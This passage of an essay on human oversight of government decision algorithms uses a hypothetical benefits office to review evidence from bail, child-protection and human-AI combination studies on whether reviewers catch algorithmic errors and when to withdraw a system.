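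An assessment should also break down detection, appeals and corrections by group, because two groups with the same error rate can have very different chances of getting an error corrected. It should do the same for overrides. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A single override rate for each court would not have revealed that difference.

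The office should also publish the counts behind every percentage, which are missing from the American insurers' figures. The counts matter most for small groups, where a 40% error rate could mean that 2 of 5 audited refusals were wrong. If a group is so small that a count might identify someone, the office can combine figures from several quarters.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

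In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) argues that governments rely on human oversight when they should not. The 41 policies he examined assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests they can't. People defer to bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they often make decisions less accurate or less fair. Training and explanations don't reliably help.

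The other flaw, which follows from this, is that having a person formally in charge lets a government adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm it would otherwise struggle to defend, and blame the overseer when something goes wrong. The right to override then gives false reassurance. In the benefits office, managers might find it hard to justify a system that gets one refusal in five wrong. They may find it easier if they can say that five trained reviewers check every decision, even though those reviewers let 150 of the 200 errors through.

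Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Sterz and colleagues take the criticism seriously, but they read the research on oversight as mixed and conclude that someone has to specify the conditions under which oversight works. They disagree with Green partly about the default. Both positions allow oversight that has passed a test, but Green would keep the system out of use until its oversight has passed.

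Field evidence from child protection gives Green's critics more support. In Allegheny County, where staff had resisted faulty risk scores, Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found that racial and socioeconomic disparities were substantially smaller in the decisions staff made with the tool than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 observations in another American county. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and for randomly selected families they could consult a risk score from 1 to 20. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose cases came with the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The gains were concentrated in complex cases. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their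 notes suggest that it directed their attention to information the algorithm lacked, such as recent changes in the family.

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimated how well the algorithm could have done, and concluded that the teams with the tool probably outperformed it. This is good evidence that people can improve on what an algorithm would do alone. But the teams discussed each family and reached their own decision, using the score as one piece of information, whereas the benefits office asks a lone reviewer to approve a finished decision in under four minutes.

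Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report another successful trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score, services and foster placements increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The trial found no evidence of wider racial disparities. Because it compared supervisors with and without the score, it shows that the score helped them, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

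### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

It matters for oversight whether people or the AI are better at the task, and the average conceals this. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and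 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as in the benefits office. People and AI together did worse on tasks with fixed options, such as grant or refuse, than on tasks like writing. But many of the experiments used crowdworkers or students, and the results varied widely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

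Later work suggests that the loss persists. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, but this part of the analysis was exploratory and can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

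Two other studies help to explain the shortfall. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. A person can improve on the AI only on those items, and simply combining the two sets of judgements raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This can happen because they also stop rejecting correct answers. An office that tracked only overall accuracy would then think its reviewers had improved, when they had become worse at correcting the AI's errors, which is what it needs them to do.

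The kind of assistance affects how much people rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. They relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. The benefits office could try the second approach by having the system highlight the relevant payslips and letters without recommending a decision.

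An office can't tell from any of these averages whether its own reviewers help. Office A's reviewers reduce mistakes from 200 to 160, while Office B's increase them. The research is consistent with both results, so each office has to make the comparison itself.

### Better review, or no system

If the results are poor, the office should find out whether its reviewers could do the job under good conditions. It could give them files with known answers, complete evidence, 15 minutes for each and no penalty for objecting. If they caught 80% of the wrong refusals instead of 25%, better review would be worth paying for, because it would cut the uncorrected errors from 96 to about 26 under the formula above. If they caught only 35%, 83 errors would remain, and the office would have to repair the system or stop using it.

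Some faults call for withdrawing the system, however good the reviewers are. Robodebt's income averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, so a reviewer who carefully checked the arithmetic would still have approved an invalid demand. Withdrawal is also called for when the harm is severe and nobody can detect the error in time. If the errors are confined to one kind of claim, such as those involving hospital stays, the office may need to withdraw the system only from those claims.

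Withdrawing the system also has drawbacks. Reading all 10,000 claims without it would take 21 reviewers, and with only five, claimants would wait months. People also make mistakes. To learn how many, the office could have staff decide 100 random claims a month without the system, which would take about 25 hours, and audit those decisions as well. This would also keep their skills in use. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and an office that has lost that expertise can no longer switch the system off safely.

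As a middle course, the office could let the system recommend grants but not refusals, and send the other 1,000 claims to reviewers without a recommendation, for a full 15-minute reading. This would fit within the hours it already has. Reviewers would soon guess that the claims reaching them were doubtful, so the office should mix in some that the system would have granted. The office would still need to audit the grants, which would get even less attention than they do now.

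Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. The office can at least decide this before it sees the results. It might give itself three months to reach the 60% detection rate. If it failed, it would stop issuing refusals based on the system's recommendations until a new test showed its reviewers could catch the errors.
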